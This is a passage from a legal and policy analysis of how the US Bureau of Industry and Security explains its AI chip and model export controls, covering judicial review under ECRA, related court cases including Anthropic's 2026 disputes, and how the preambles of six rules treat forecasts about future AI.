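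In 2022 BIS said its rule was not a "significant regulatory action," and so not subject to OIRA review, because it pertained to a military or foreign affairs function. The executive order requiring that review excludes such rules, but the exclusion doesn't cover regulations on the "import or export of non-defense articles and services." AI chips are mostly commercial products, so BIS's claim looks doubtful unless the chips count as defense articles, and BIS did not explain how the exclusion applied. This gives drafters a more specific motive than the APA does to describe chips in military terms. The motive is probably weak, though, because OIRA makes the final decision about which rules are significant and no exporter can sue to enforce the order.

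The exclusion and its exception are still in force, unchanged in the White House's *Executive Order 12866 (amended by EO 14215)* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have relied on the exclusion for every major chip rule, since the Federal Register's online record marks its AI Diffusion Rule (2025) as "significant." If officials chose military language to avoid White House review, they had apparently stopped trying to avoid it by the time they issued that rule, their most ambitious.

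Section 4821 itself contains one requirement to give reasons. The President must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR, "with an explanation of the intent and rationale." The Act does not demand reasons this directly in a rule's preamble. But the section sets no minimum notice period, does not require publication, and does not say how detailed the explanation must be. Officials who wanted to keep a forecast out of the Federal Register could still include it in the notice to the committees. If the committees released these notices, researchers could use them to test whether the public reasons differ from the private ones.

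### The comments on the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was also an interim final rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. According to the bureau's notice announcing the rule, this was 120 days from publication, and exporters had a full year to meet a few security requirements.

To justify the delay, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted ECRA's clause on American leadership in science and technology and its call for "transparent, predictable, and timely" controls. BIS reasoned that the rule put new worldwide requirements on a fast-developing industry, so companies should have time to study it and comment first. Using the leadership clause as a reason to go slowly fits the clause's warnings about the damage controls can do. The preamble also discussed developments further in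 the future than the 2022 preamble did, as we would expect if the inference about urgency is right. But this compares only two rules, and the later one also covered AI models, which are hard to discuss without mentioning what they may become able to do.

The delay did not ensure that BIS could consider objections before companies had to comply, because comments were due the same day as compliance. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, filed a month early to give the new Trump administration time to react. It objected that BIS had written the rule "without formal industry consultation." The trade associations that wrote to Biden had made the same complaint on the day BIS released the rule.

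By mid-May 2025 the government had counted 67 comments, several of which addressed BIS's reasons for the rule. In the preamble, BIS had claimed that the rule would address "only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI and leave most AI technology alone. The chip association called this "simply incorrect." It argued that the controls reached older chips and consumer products, including some used in gaming, education and agriculture, with "no nexus to national security." It also found no explanation for leaving NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia out of the most trusted group of countries, or for giving India and Luxembourg the same limit on computing power.

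These objections are about whether the rule fits the reasons for it. The association did not argue that BIS was wrong to worry about the future of AI. One of its best technical points was also a forecast, that an exception meant to spare ordinary sales would soon be too small. Some of its members had seen the processing performance of their products grow nearly fourfold in two years and expected it to double or triple again.

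Supporters of the rule readily made arguments about the future. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to "winning strategic competition with China" and to stopping chip smuggling. The company's summary the next day, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), tied the case for controls to "powerful new AI systems" that developers would build "in the coming years." The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued along similar lines. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* made preserving America's lead in AI its first objective, though it warned that overly broad rules could stifle legitimate trade. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, gave more traditional reasons in its comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, stressing China's use of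 AI to build military and economic strength.

This episode offers little support for any fear at BIS that a forecast would attract hostile comments. The chip association focused on scope, cost and foreign competition, and some of the rule's supporters made bolder predictions than those in a typical preamble. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) listed Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Senate Republicans and European Union officials among the rule's other critics. The comments may have contributed to BIS's decision in May not to enforce the rule, but politics probably did too. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, had already told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule.

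### Letters instead of rules

BIS can avoid publishing anything by sending a company an is-informed letter, which usually becomes public only when the company has to warn its investors.

Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it needed a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. According to the company, the government said the requirement would address the risk of customers putting the chips to a "military end use" or passing them to a "military end user." Nvidia warned that it could lose about $400 million in quarterly sales to China. AMD confirmed receiving a similar requirement for its MI250 chip but said much less about the reason.

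In April 2025 another letter restricted Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia reported that the government this time cited the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China." The company expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion, so a letter without a preamble can cost as much as a major rule.

Both reasons closely follow parts of the EAR that let BIS send such letters. One part covers military end uses and end users, and the other is the supercomputer control that BIS created in October 2022. Officials changed their stated reason from military use to supercomputers, while the products remained data center chips for AI. This is good evidence that the legal basis for a control can supply the wording of its stated reason, although outsiders have only Nvidia's brief account of each letter.

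The supercomputer reason is also close to a concern about AI itself. The EAR define a supercomputer by its computing power and physical size, whatever its purpose, so a large cluster for training AI models can qualify. BIS could therefore restrict chips for such a cluster without mentioning a weapon or predicting what the resulting models would do. The only prediction in the letter was about where the chips might end up.

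On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter to impose export controls on AI models instead of chips. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, after 19 days, which is about a third of an ordinary comment period.

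## Can a court overturn a control for weak reasons?

A court can usually overturn a federal rule if the agency gave weak reasons for it, but Congress removed that power for most export controls. A company suing over a chip control must show that BIS broke a clear limit in a statute or violated the Constitution, and a weak explanation alone isn't enough to show either. Courts still examine the government's reasons in related cases, such as those over the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies. These cases are the best guide to how courts would review BIS's controls without the exemption.

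### How courts normally judge an agency's reasons

Under the APA, a court can set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or beyond the agency's authority. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), courts have had to judge the action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganization, citing earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the Commission, and refused to consider a better argument its lawyers made later. The Commission then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. An agency that loses over weak reasons can therefore often try again with better ones, but its lawyers can't supply them in court.

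A court can also reject a reason as a pretext. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, wanted to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question from the start and had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back, even though it thought the department could lawfully have asked the question.

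In the census case, the Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency had other reasons it didn't state. It rejected the census explanation because that explanation had played almost no part in the decision. Officials who write chip controls talk about future AI in speeches and about China's military in the preambles to their rules. If they worried about both and published only the worry about China's military, their rule would probably pass this test, but it would fail if they had made up that worry.

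Courts applying ordinary review don't disfavor forecasts either. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld nuclear regulators' assumption that permanently buried waste would release no significant radiation. It told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. BIS would have to explain a prediction about AI and address contrary evidence, as it would for a claim about China's navy.

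### The bar on ordinary review

APA review does not directly apply to most chip controls, because ECRA exempts them from the APA's provisions on court review as well as its rulemaking procedures. According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department's actions from APA review. Congress kept that exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018.

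FedEx tried to get around the bar on APA review. In 2017, BIS had accused the company of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to listed parties in France and Pakistan. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the one on the Entity List. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that BIS had no authority to punish a carrier for helping with a violation it didn't know about. FedEx pointed out that Congress had barred only APA review, not every lawsuit, and asked the court to interpret the statute roughly as it would in an ordinary case.

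The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused FedEx's request. Judge Millett (2022) wrote in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* that the company was asking for the equivalent of the lawsuit Congress had prohibited. A challenger can still seek ultra vires review, a much older kind of suit whose name is Latin for "beyond the powers." The challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory," so ordinary mistakes of law or fact are not enough.

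### The Changji Esquel case

Eleven days later, another panel of the D.C. Circuit applied this test to BIS's reasons for listing a company. Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the United States has found that the Chinese government imprisons Uyghurs and subjects them to forced labor. In July 2020 BIS added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List, saying that Changji practiced forced labor. Changji denied this and asked BIS for relief. The company and its parent also sued and sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the listing during the case. A district judge refused the injunction in November 2021, and the companies appealed.

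Changji's main argument was that Congress never authorized BIS to list entities over forced labor. Congress tied the list of threatening foreign persons to clause (2)(A), which doesn't mention human rights. The government replied, according to MLex (2022), that Congress "nowhere prohibited" listing entities that pose a different threat.

In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) wrote for a unanimous panel that sided with the government. The Act lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry it out, and protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes. Changji's lawyers had conceded that BIS could probably keep a separate list of human rights abusers, so they had trouble explaining why it couldn't put them on the existing one. They also relied on traditional rules for reading statutes, such as the rule that naming some grounds implies excluding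 others. Katsas answered that these rules can settle a close case but can't turn Congress's silence into a clear prohibition. He added that courts owe the executive branch extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

Changji's second argument was that the published notice had none of the "specific and articulable facts" that BIS's own regulation requires for a listing. Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could make an action ultra vires. Even if it could, he wrote, courts should not "flyspeck" an agency's findings or explanation in this kind of review, because judging their adequacy would largely recreate the review Congress had barred. The panel compared the suit to a "Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw in American football, and affirmed the denial of the injunction.

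The second answer matters more for chip controls. A court that won't ask whether BIS had specific facts about a named company is unlikely to ask whether it had enough evidence for a paragraph about AI. The first answer also gives drafters more options, since "any other action" could serve the Act's clauses on foreign policy or technological leadership as well as its clause on human rights. A chip rule justified only by a forecast would therefore have a good chance of surviving a challenge in the D.C. Circuit, though the panel ruled at an early stage of one case about one company.

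### The routes that remain

A challenger who files in another court can't expect a much easier test. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), opponents of a private storage site for nuclear waste brought an ultra vires claim after failing to qualify for ordinary review. The Supreme Court rejected it, warned that such claims could become an easy way around limits on judicial review, and repeated the comparison to a Hail Mary pass.

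An ultra vires claim under ECRA would be strongest if it rested on a specific command, such as section 4815's rule that no fee may be charged for considering a license application. A company that BIS made to pay for a license could cite that rule, along with the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The requirement to use controls "only to the extent necessary" is a weaker basis because it calls for judgment. Lawfare makes a related point about a Pentagon statute that also restricts lawsuits: a bar on reviewing actions taken under a statute doesn't protect actions outside it. But all these claims concern what BIS had the power to do, so a better explanation in a rule's preamble would seldom change the result.

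Companies can still bring constitutional claims, since section 4821 mentions only the APA, but these are hard to win against a general rule. FedEx argued that punishing it without fault violated due process. The district court found that BIS's approach was a rational way to prevent violations, and FedEx didn't appeal that part. The Constitution also doesn't usually require the government to hear each affected company before regulating an industry, and Chinese companies without a presence in the United States may have no due process rights. A letter to one American company is easier to challenge, especially if the company can show that officials were punishing it for its opinions.

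### Does *Loper Bright* change the odds?

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. BIS relies heavily on the undefined phrase "national security," so Moloney warns that a court could now define it narrowly.

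Moloney's model for such a case is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). There the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, used dictionaries, precedent and the surrounding text to interpret the word "property" in the emergency powers statute that BIS once relied on. The judges concluded that the word didn't cover self-running cryptocurrency software that nobody could own or control, and that Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the software, even though it had a national security purpose for doing so.

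Moloney still expects BIS to win most disputes over the Entity List, because ECRA connects national security with many kinds of activity and because courts respect expert findings of fact. Moloney wants BIS to improve its chances by telling listed companies the facts behind a decision and citing the specific ECRA provision it relies on. Thorough and consistent reasoning may still persuade a court that no longer defers automatically. If BIS followed this advice in its chip rules, it would probably use more military language, since the military clauses are the easiest to cite. But Moloney also suggests that an open appeal to economic security might be "more honest and less prone to challenge" in marginal cases.

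*Loper Bright* probably matters less for ECRA than Moloney's warning suggests. The Supreme Court based the decision largely on section 706 of Title 5, one of the APA sections from which Congress exempted ECRA. Treasury had no such exemption in *Van Loon*. The D.C. Circuit also didn't need *Chevron* to rule for BIS in 2022, because it said the ultra vires test was harder on challengers than *Chevron* was. A judge could decide that the Constitution requires courts to interpret statutes independently, even without the APA, but to rule against BIS would still have to find its reading an extreme error, not just the second-best reading.

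### Secret evidence and predictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) sets out a procedure for court cases about BIS actions based wholly or partly on classified information. The government may submit that information to the court *in camera* and *ex parte*, meaning in private and without showing it to the other side. BIS added that the procedure gives nobody a right to judicial review. The same rule keeps new regulations out of BIS's internal appeals process, although a company can ask at any time for a regulation to be changed.

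This procedure gives BIS less reason to put evidence in a rule's preamble. If an intelligence report is the best support for a control, BIS can keep it out of the Federal Register and still show it to a judge. The procedure would work as well for a classified forecast about AI as for a classified report on missile design.

A judge may prefer not to rely on classified evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government had filed classified material under seal, but the Court based its ruling on the public record alone. One of the government's main reasons for the law was that China might use the company to collect data on some 170 million American users. The Court accepted this as a reasonable inference even if China had not yet done so, noting that lawmakers often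 have to forecast events without complete proof.

TikTok had raised a free speech claim, and courts examine the government's reasons more closely for such a claim than they examine BIS's reasons under ECRA. A forecast about AI should therefore get at least as much deference in an export control case. The comparison isn't exact, because the Court was deferring to Congress as well as to the executive branch, and it had public evidence that China had spent years gathering data on Americans. A 2022 forecast about AI systems that nobody had built would have had less evidence behind it. A lawyer who had read the TikTok decision would want to support a prediction with evidence of what China was already doing, but would have little reason to delete the prediction.

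### The Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies

Congress has repeatedly told the Pentagon to list Chinese companies with military ties. It did not exempt those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the lists show how courts treat security reasons under ordinary review.

In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, one of the world's largest phone makers, on a list that would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon gave two main reasons. Xiaomi's founder had received a Chinese government award for contributing to the country's development, and the company was investing heavily in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations. A federal judge in Washington suspended the listing that March. He found that hundreds of other business leaders had received the award and that 5G and AI were becoming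 standard in consumer electronics. Two months later the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

In the Xiaomi case, the Pentagon had to show that the company had ties to the Chinese military or government of the kind the statute described, and investing in a technology that armies also want didn't prove that. The judge did not reject a forecast about AI, so agencies needn't read the decision as a warning against reasons based on emerging technology. A chip control restricts the technology itself, so BIS needn't prove anything about a particular buyer.

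The Pentagon won two cases in 2025 under a newer statute that also covers companies contributing to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion," the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In July another judge in Washington upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars and robots. In September the same judge upheld the listing of DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones. He rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons in the DJI case, including a claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company, but accepted others, including that DJI's drones had substantial military uses despite the company's policy against them. The broader statute and fuller evidence probably explain much of why the Pentagon did better than in 2021.

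DJI's case suggests that a court can uphold a decision despite a weak extra reason if a strong one is enough to support it on its own. By that logic, BIS could add a paragraph on future AI to a well-documented military justification at little legal risk, even under ordinary judicial review.

### A ruling against thin security reasons

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (August 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California went much further than the Xiaomi judge. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been buying Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Secretary told defense contractors to stop doing business with it.

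The department gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. There, the department relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models once they were running on national security systems. It later backed away from that claim and mainly argued that it could no longer trust a company that had criticized it in public. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no articulable basis for expecting that from Anthropic.

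Three parts of the ruling could affect how an agency writes its reasons, and the first is about predictions. The department argued that the court should give it the most deference on forecasts of supply chain risk, because making them was its special expertise. The court replied that even under "maximum deference" the department needed some basis for its forecast.

The *Chenery* rule also had some effect. The department told the court that its ordinary contracting powers couldn't deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but the court noted that the memorandum hadn't mentioned this concern.

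Finally, the court compared the stated reason with what officials said and did. A few days before the designation, the Secretary had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. Immediately after the designation, the department was still negotiating a contract with the company. The court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. An agency under ordinary review therefore has to consider whether its stated reasons are consistent with its officials' speeches, emails and later deals. BIS officials have produced many of all three.

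The government also violated the statute by omitting the required discussion of less intrusive measures from its six identical notices to congressional committees. Anthropic could enforce this requirement through the APA, but an exporter has no obvious way to enforce BIS's similar duty to explain its amendments to two committees.

Anthropic won its free speech, due process and Administrative Procedure Act claims, but lost its claim that the government had exceeded its legal authority and violated the separation of powers. The court also quoted a 2026 ruling in Hesai's case to support the point that judges can't presume a company's response would have made no difference, so the 2025 decision wasn't the final ruling on Hesai.

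### The suit over the June 2026 letter

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of June 12, 2026 led to a suit under ECRA itself. The plaintiff, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The letter required a license for any foreign national to use the models, and some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. After Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, Legion sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the letter. It argued that the letter went beyond what ECRA and the emergency powers statute allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

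The government gave no public reasons at first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that this had led some people to speculate that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter, which became known later: the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies under Section 1758, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The Miami Herald quoted an export control expert as saying the Commerce Department had never used the Section 1758 power.

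Both grounds were open to serious criticism. Mayer Brown points out that the military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. The users it cut off included Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models for dangers. BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export controls in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill that would let BIS control such use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an unprecedented use of export control law.

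Under ordinary review, a challenger would have a promising argument that a worldwide ban is broader than a reason about military intelligence can support. That argument is much less promising under the Changji Esquel decision. BIS's old opinions aren't a statutory prohibition, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit gave no weight to a pending bill that would have settled the question in that case. Legion's best argument is probably that Congress tied interim controls to technologies identified through a process with public comment, because that at least comes from the Act's own text.

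The government soon removed the most urgent reason for a ruling by withdrawing the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and that the June 12 controls "are withdrawn." A letter can therefore have most of its effect before a court rules.

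Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon, did not join Legion's case. When asked about Legion's case, it pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership." A company that needs export licenses, or just the government's goodwill, has good reason to negotiate first, so the biggest exporters are less likely to sue, whatever their chances in court.

### Would lawyers draft defensively anyway?

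A court is very unlikely to overturn a published chip rule because its reasons are weak. The risk is larger for a letter that stretches BIS's authority over one American company, but the main danger there is that a court finds BIS lacked the power to issue the letter or acted from a bad motive. If officials left forecasts out of preambles because they expected to lose in court, they greatly overestimated the risk.

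However, lawyers often guard against small risks, and there is some evidence that BIS's lawyers do. In the 2020 rule on classified evidence, BIS justified skipping public comment by finding "good cause" under the APA, although ECRA had already exempted it from needing good cause. In 2022, BIS claimed two separate exemptions for the first chip rule. In March 2023, eight months after winning against Changji, it amended its regulations to confirm that human rights abuses are a ground for listing. That amendment may have been meant as much for foreign governments as for judges, but it also closed off an argument that BIS had already defeated.

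Such caution is sensible. BIS sometimes cites the emergency powers statute alongside ECRA, and a challenger could argue that its authority under that statute is not exempt from review. Congress could also narrow the exemption in section 4821. A preamble stays on the record for years, so a lawyer in 2022 might have wanted one that would hold up under stricter rules.

Defensive drafting explains why a preamble would include a well-supported military reason. It explains much less well why a forecast would be missing, since courts allow predictions and, as in DJI's case, can uphold a decision on its stronger reasons. A cautious lawyer might still cut a forecast that officials couldn't document, or one that made the control look like an attempt to hold back a commercial rival. A forecast could also conflict with later policy. If BIS had written in 2022 that chips like the H200 would decide who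 led the world in AI, its lawyers would have had difficulty explaining why it made those chips easier to sell to China in January 2026.

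## What do the rules say about future AI?

BIS has written about future AI in several of its chip rules, but it has generally avoided predicting when AI will gain particular capabilities. It looked furthest ahead in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, where it wrote that improving models "will enable malicious actors" to threaten national security. BIS issued both that rule and the October 2022 rule under ECRA, with the same exemptions, though the 2022 rule was almost entirely about what China was already doing. ECRA therefore doesn't stop BIS from including forecasts in preambles, though it may still affect how BIS words them.

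### Six rules compared

For each rule, the table shows which harms BIS named and whether it described them as present, possible or future. It also shows what evidence BIS cited, which clause of ECRA's policy statement (section 4811) it used, and whether it predicted a date or a level of AI capability. The entries cover the opening statement of reasons, before BIS goes through its amendments one by one. The December 2024 entries come from the press release, where BIS listed the aims of the rule and of a companion rule adding companies to the Entity List.

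| Rule | Harms named | Verbs | Evidence cited | Policy clause | Date or capability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Military modernization, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance | Mostly present: "are being used" | Earlier Entity List notices, 2021 intelligence assessment | None | 2030, as China's own target for AI leadership |
| October 2023 | The same, plus China overtaking the US military | "can be used," "seeks to use" | None | (3), leadership | None |
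| December 2024 (press release) | Advanced weapons, military uses of AI | "can be used," "has the potential to" | None | None | A change in warfare, undated |
| January 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military and intelligence uses, surveillance | "may continue," "will enable," "could" | Intelligence and homeland security assessments, presidential memorandum | (2)(G), (3) and (5) | Much larger computing clusters by 2030, no dated capability |
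| January 2026 | Loss of American technological superiority | Present: BIS "finds this action necessary" | None | None, though the wording resembles (3) | None |
| November 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyberattacks, "algorithmic theft," disinformation | "can be used," "could threaten" | None | None | None |

Weapons appear in every row except January 2026, the only one of the six rules meant mainly to loosen a control. ECRA could help explain this, since a weapons reason satisfies so many of its clauses. But Congress didn't rewrite the Act's purposes between the 2022 and 2023 rules, so ECRA can't explain why BIS changed its wording from "are being used" to "can be used".

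Whether a rule was subject to White House review doesn't explain the differences either. BIS classed the 2022 rule as not "significant," which exempted it from review. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also lists the December 2024 rule as "Nonsignificant." The January 2025 and January 2026 rules were both significant, but the 2025 rule contains the most about future AI and the 2026 rule contains nothing about it.

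### From "are being used" to "can be used"

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing systems to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive electronic warfare" (software that learns to recognize and counter an enemy's signals). BIS said China was also using such systems for the calculations involved in designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles, and to monitor and track Chinese citizens with AI.

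These are strong claims about a broad category, but BIS didn't say that any particular chip on its new list had helped design a particular weapon. China had supercomputers built with its own processors, so the sentence about weapons design could have been true even if no American AI chip had reached a weapons laboratory. The case for controlling the newest chips still depended on predicting that China's military would use them in the same ways.

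The only forward-looking statement about AI in the opening is that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030," a target China published in 2017. BIS didn't say whether China would succeed or what the leading AI systems of 2030 would be able to do. But the target mattered to BIS's argument. A few sentences later, BIS wrote that it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for harmful uses, which is an aim about future systems. Kendler, the BIS assistant secretary, also repeated the 2030 target in the press release, next to the claims about surveillance and military modernization.

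A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put AI models at the center of its explanation. It wrote that advanced models, trained on advanced chips, "can be used to improve the design and use" of weapons and surveillance systems. The 2022 explanation had instead described supercomputers doing weapons calculations. BIS added that China wanted such models as part of an effort to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. This implies a forecast about AI's capabilities, because a country would hardly rely on AI to overtake the American military unless it expected AI to become very useful in war. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave the more familiar message that the controls kept a clear focus on military applications.

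BIS came closer to a forecast in its press release of December 2, 2024. Its two stated objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that "has the potential to change the future of warfare" and to impair China's effort to build its own chip industry. The phrase about warfare combines a military use with a prediction about what AI might do, but BIS gave no date or probability for that prediction.

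The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also changed the tense when it later described its first rule. In January 2025, it wrote that it had determined in 2022 that certain foreign military and intelligence services "would use" advanced AI for decision-making, electronic warfare and other military purposes. The 2022 preamble gave a nearly identical list but said that China was already using AI in these ways. The 2025 description also does not name China, perhaps because the controls covered many more countries by then.

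A lawyer may have preferred "would" because it is the verb in ECRA's military-potential test. It is also the ordinary English way to report an earlier judgment about the future. The preambles contain enough mistakes that a single word is weak evidence. In 2023 BIS wrote that the controlled chips "are critical for preventing or limiting" the development of weapons of mass destruction, which wrongly implies that the chips themselves prevent weapons. In January 2025 it cited the wrong title of the U.S. Code for ECRA.

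### The evidence behind the claims

Lawyers evidently did not insist on a document for every claim in the 2022 preamble, because BIS gave sources mainly for the older kind of threat. It pointed to 28 Chinese organizations it had added to the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. Four were involved with supercomputers that officials believed had a role in nuclear explosive activities, five worked on the fastest supercomputers and had military ties, and seven supported China's military modernization or weapons programs. For China's nuclear buildup, BIS quoted the intelligence agencies. It cited nothing for its claims that China was using advanced systems to speed up military decisions or improve jamming, or that China was using AI to watch citizens. Officials may have had classified reports on all three, but in public these claims were no better documented than a forecast would have been.

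One commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to publish the policy justifications for its controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry. BIS replied in 2023 that it does try to share the background and goals of its controls with the committees, "particularly during closed" sessions. It also said it had "made every effort to share open source information" about its objectives for the new rules. So there is more reasoning behind a control than BIS publishes, and some of the unpublished reasoning may be secret. Secrecy would explain why the rules include no classified forecasts about AI, but not why they leave out the many public ones.

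By January 2025, BIS could cite official documents about AI. It took most of its list of dangers from the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of February 2024. According to that assessment, AI models could support advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that provides instructions and troubleshooting to someone without the usual skills. It also cited the Department of Homeland Security, which found in an April 2024 report that advances in AI may make it easier for governments and others to develop such weapons.

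Neither assessment existed when BIS wrote the first chip rule in 2022. This may explain the change more simply than any legal reason does. A drafter in 2022 would have had to persuade several departments to accept a new prediction, but by 2025 a drafter could repeat what other agencies had already agreed to publish.

### How far ahead the AI Diffusion Rule looked

In January 2025, BIS began its reasons by describing AI progress over the previous decade. It said models had improved strikingly at reasoning, writing code and working with images and voices, and increasingly supported "agents" that act on digital and physical systems. About the future, BIS said only that these improvements "may continue" as developers build larger and more efficient models.

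BIS was much bolder in the next sentence, writing that experts from across the government had determined that, as models get better, they "will enable malicious actors" to do things that pose "profound risks" to national security. The two sentences don't quite match, because BIS said in the first that progress may continue, then assumed in the second that it would and confidently predicted its effects. BIS probably meant that the danger is fairly certain if the models keep improving. It gave no probability that they would.

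The rule's one dated prediction is about hardware. BIS wrote that, by the end of the decade, leading developers "plan to construct clusters of advanced ICs [chips] many times larger" than existing ones. They would use these clusters to train models with many times more computation than was used for the largest models released at the time. BIS was reporting others' plans, as it was with China's 2030 target.

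BIS used this prediction to explain why controls on chips could work:

1. Developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train the most advanced models.
2. They have increased the computation behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and continue to increase it by "several multiples each year."
3. They plan much larger clusters by the end of the decade.
4. A government that controls where the chips and the finished model weights go can therefore control how advanced AI spreads.

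The growth in the second step compounds. If developers tripled the computation every year, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 240 times as much as the largest of 2025. But the argument also depends on computation remaining the main limit on progress, and BIS attributed progress only "partly" to more computing power and data. If developers learned to train equally good models on small clusters, the last step would no longer follow, even if the prediction about large clusters were accurate.

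BIS also wrote the regulation expecting AI to keep improving. It said that the risk of theft or diversion may be greatest at the "constantly advancing frontier" of AI, and it designed its control on model weights so that the cutoff would rise as developers published better open models.

In one sentence of the preamble, BIS addresses unintended harm by quoting President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, according to which "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections. BIS did not develop the idea further. ECRA may be part of the reason, because it mostly concerns what other countries, armies and terrorists do with American goods, and an accident involves no hostile user. The risk of accidents is also a poor argument for export controls, since an American company's model could cause an accident without any export.

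The rule is the main counterexample to the legal hypothesis. If ECRA, the rulemaking procedure or the fear of lawsuits kept forecasts out of preambles, this rule's preamble should have contained none, because the rule set up worldwide licensing and BIS knew industry opposed it. Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly reply that BIS used the sort of forecast a cautious lawyer would accept, one that involves a malicious user and a weapon and cites an official source. But that reply replaces the original claim with a weaker one, that legal caution affects which predictions BIS publishes and how it supports them.

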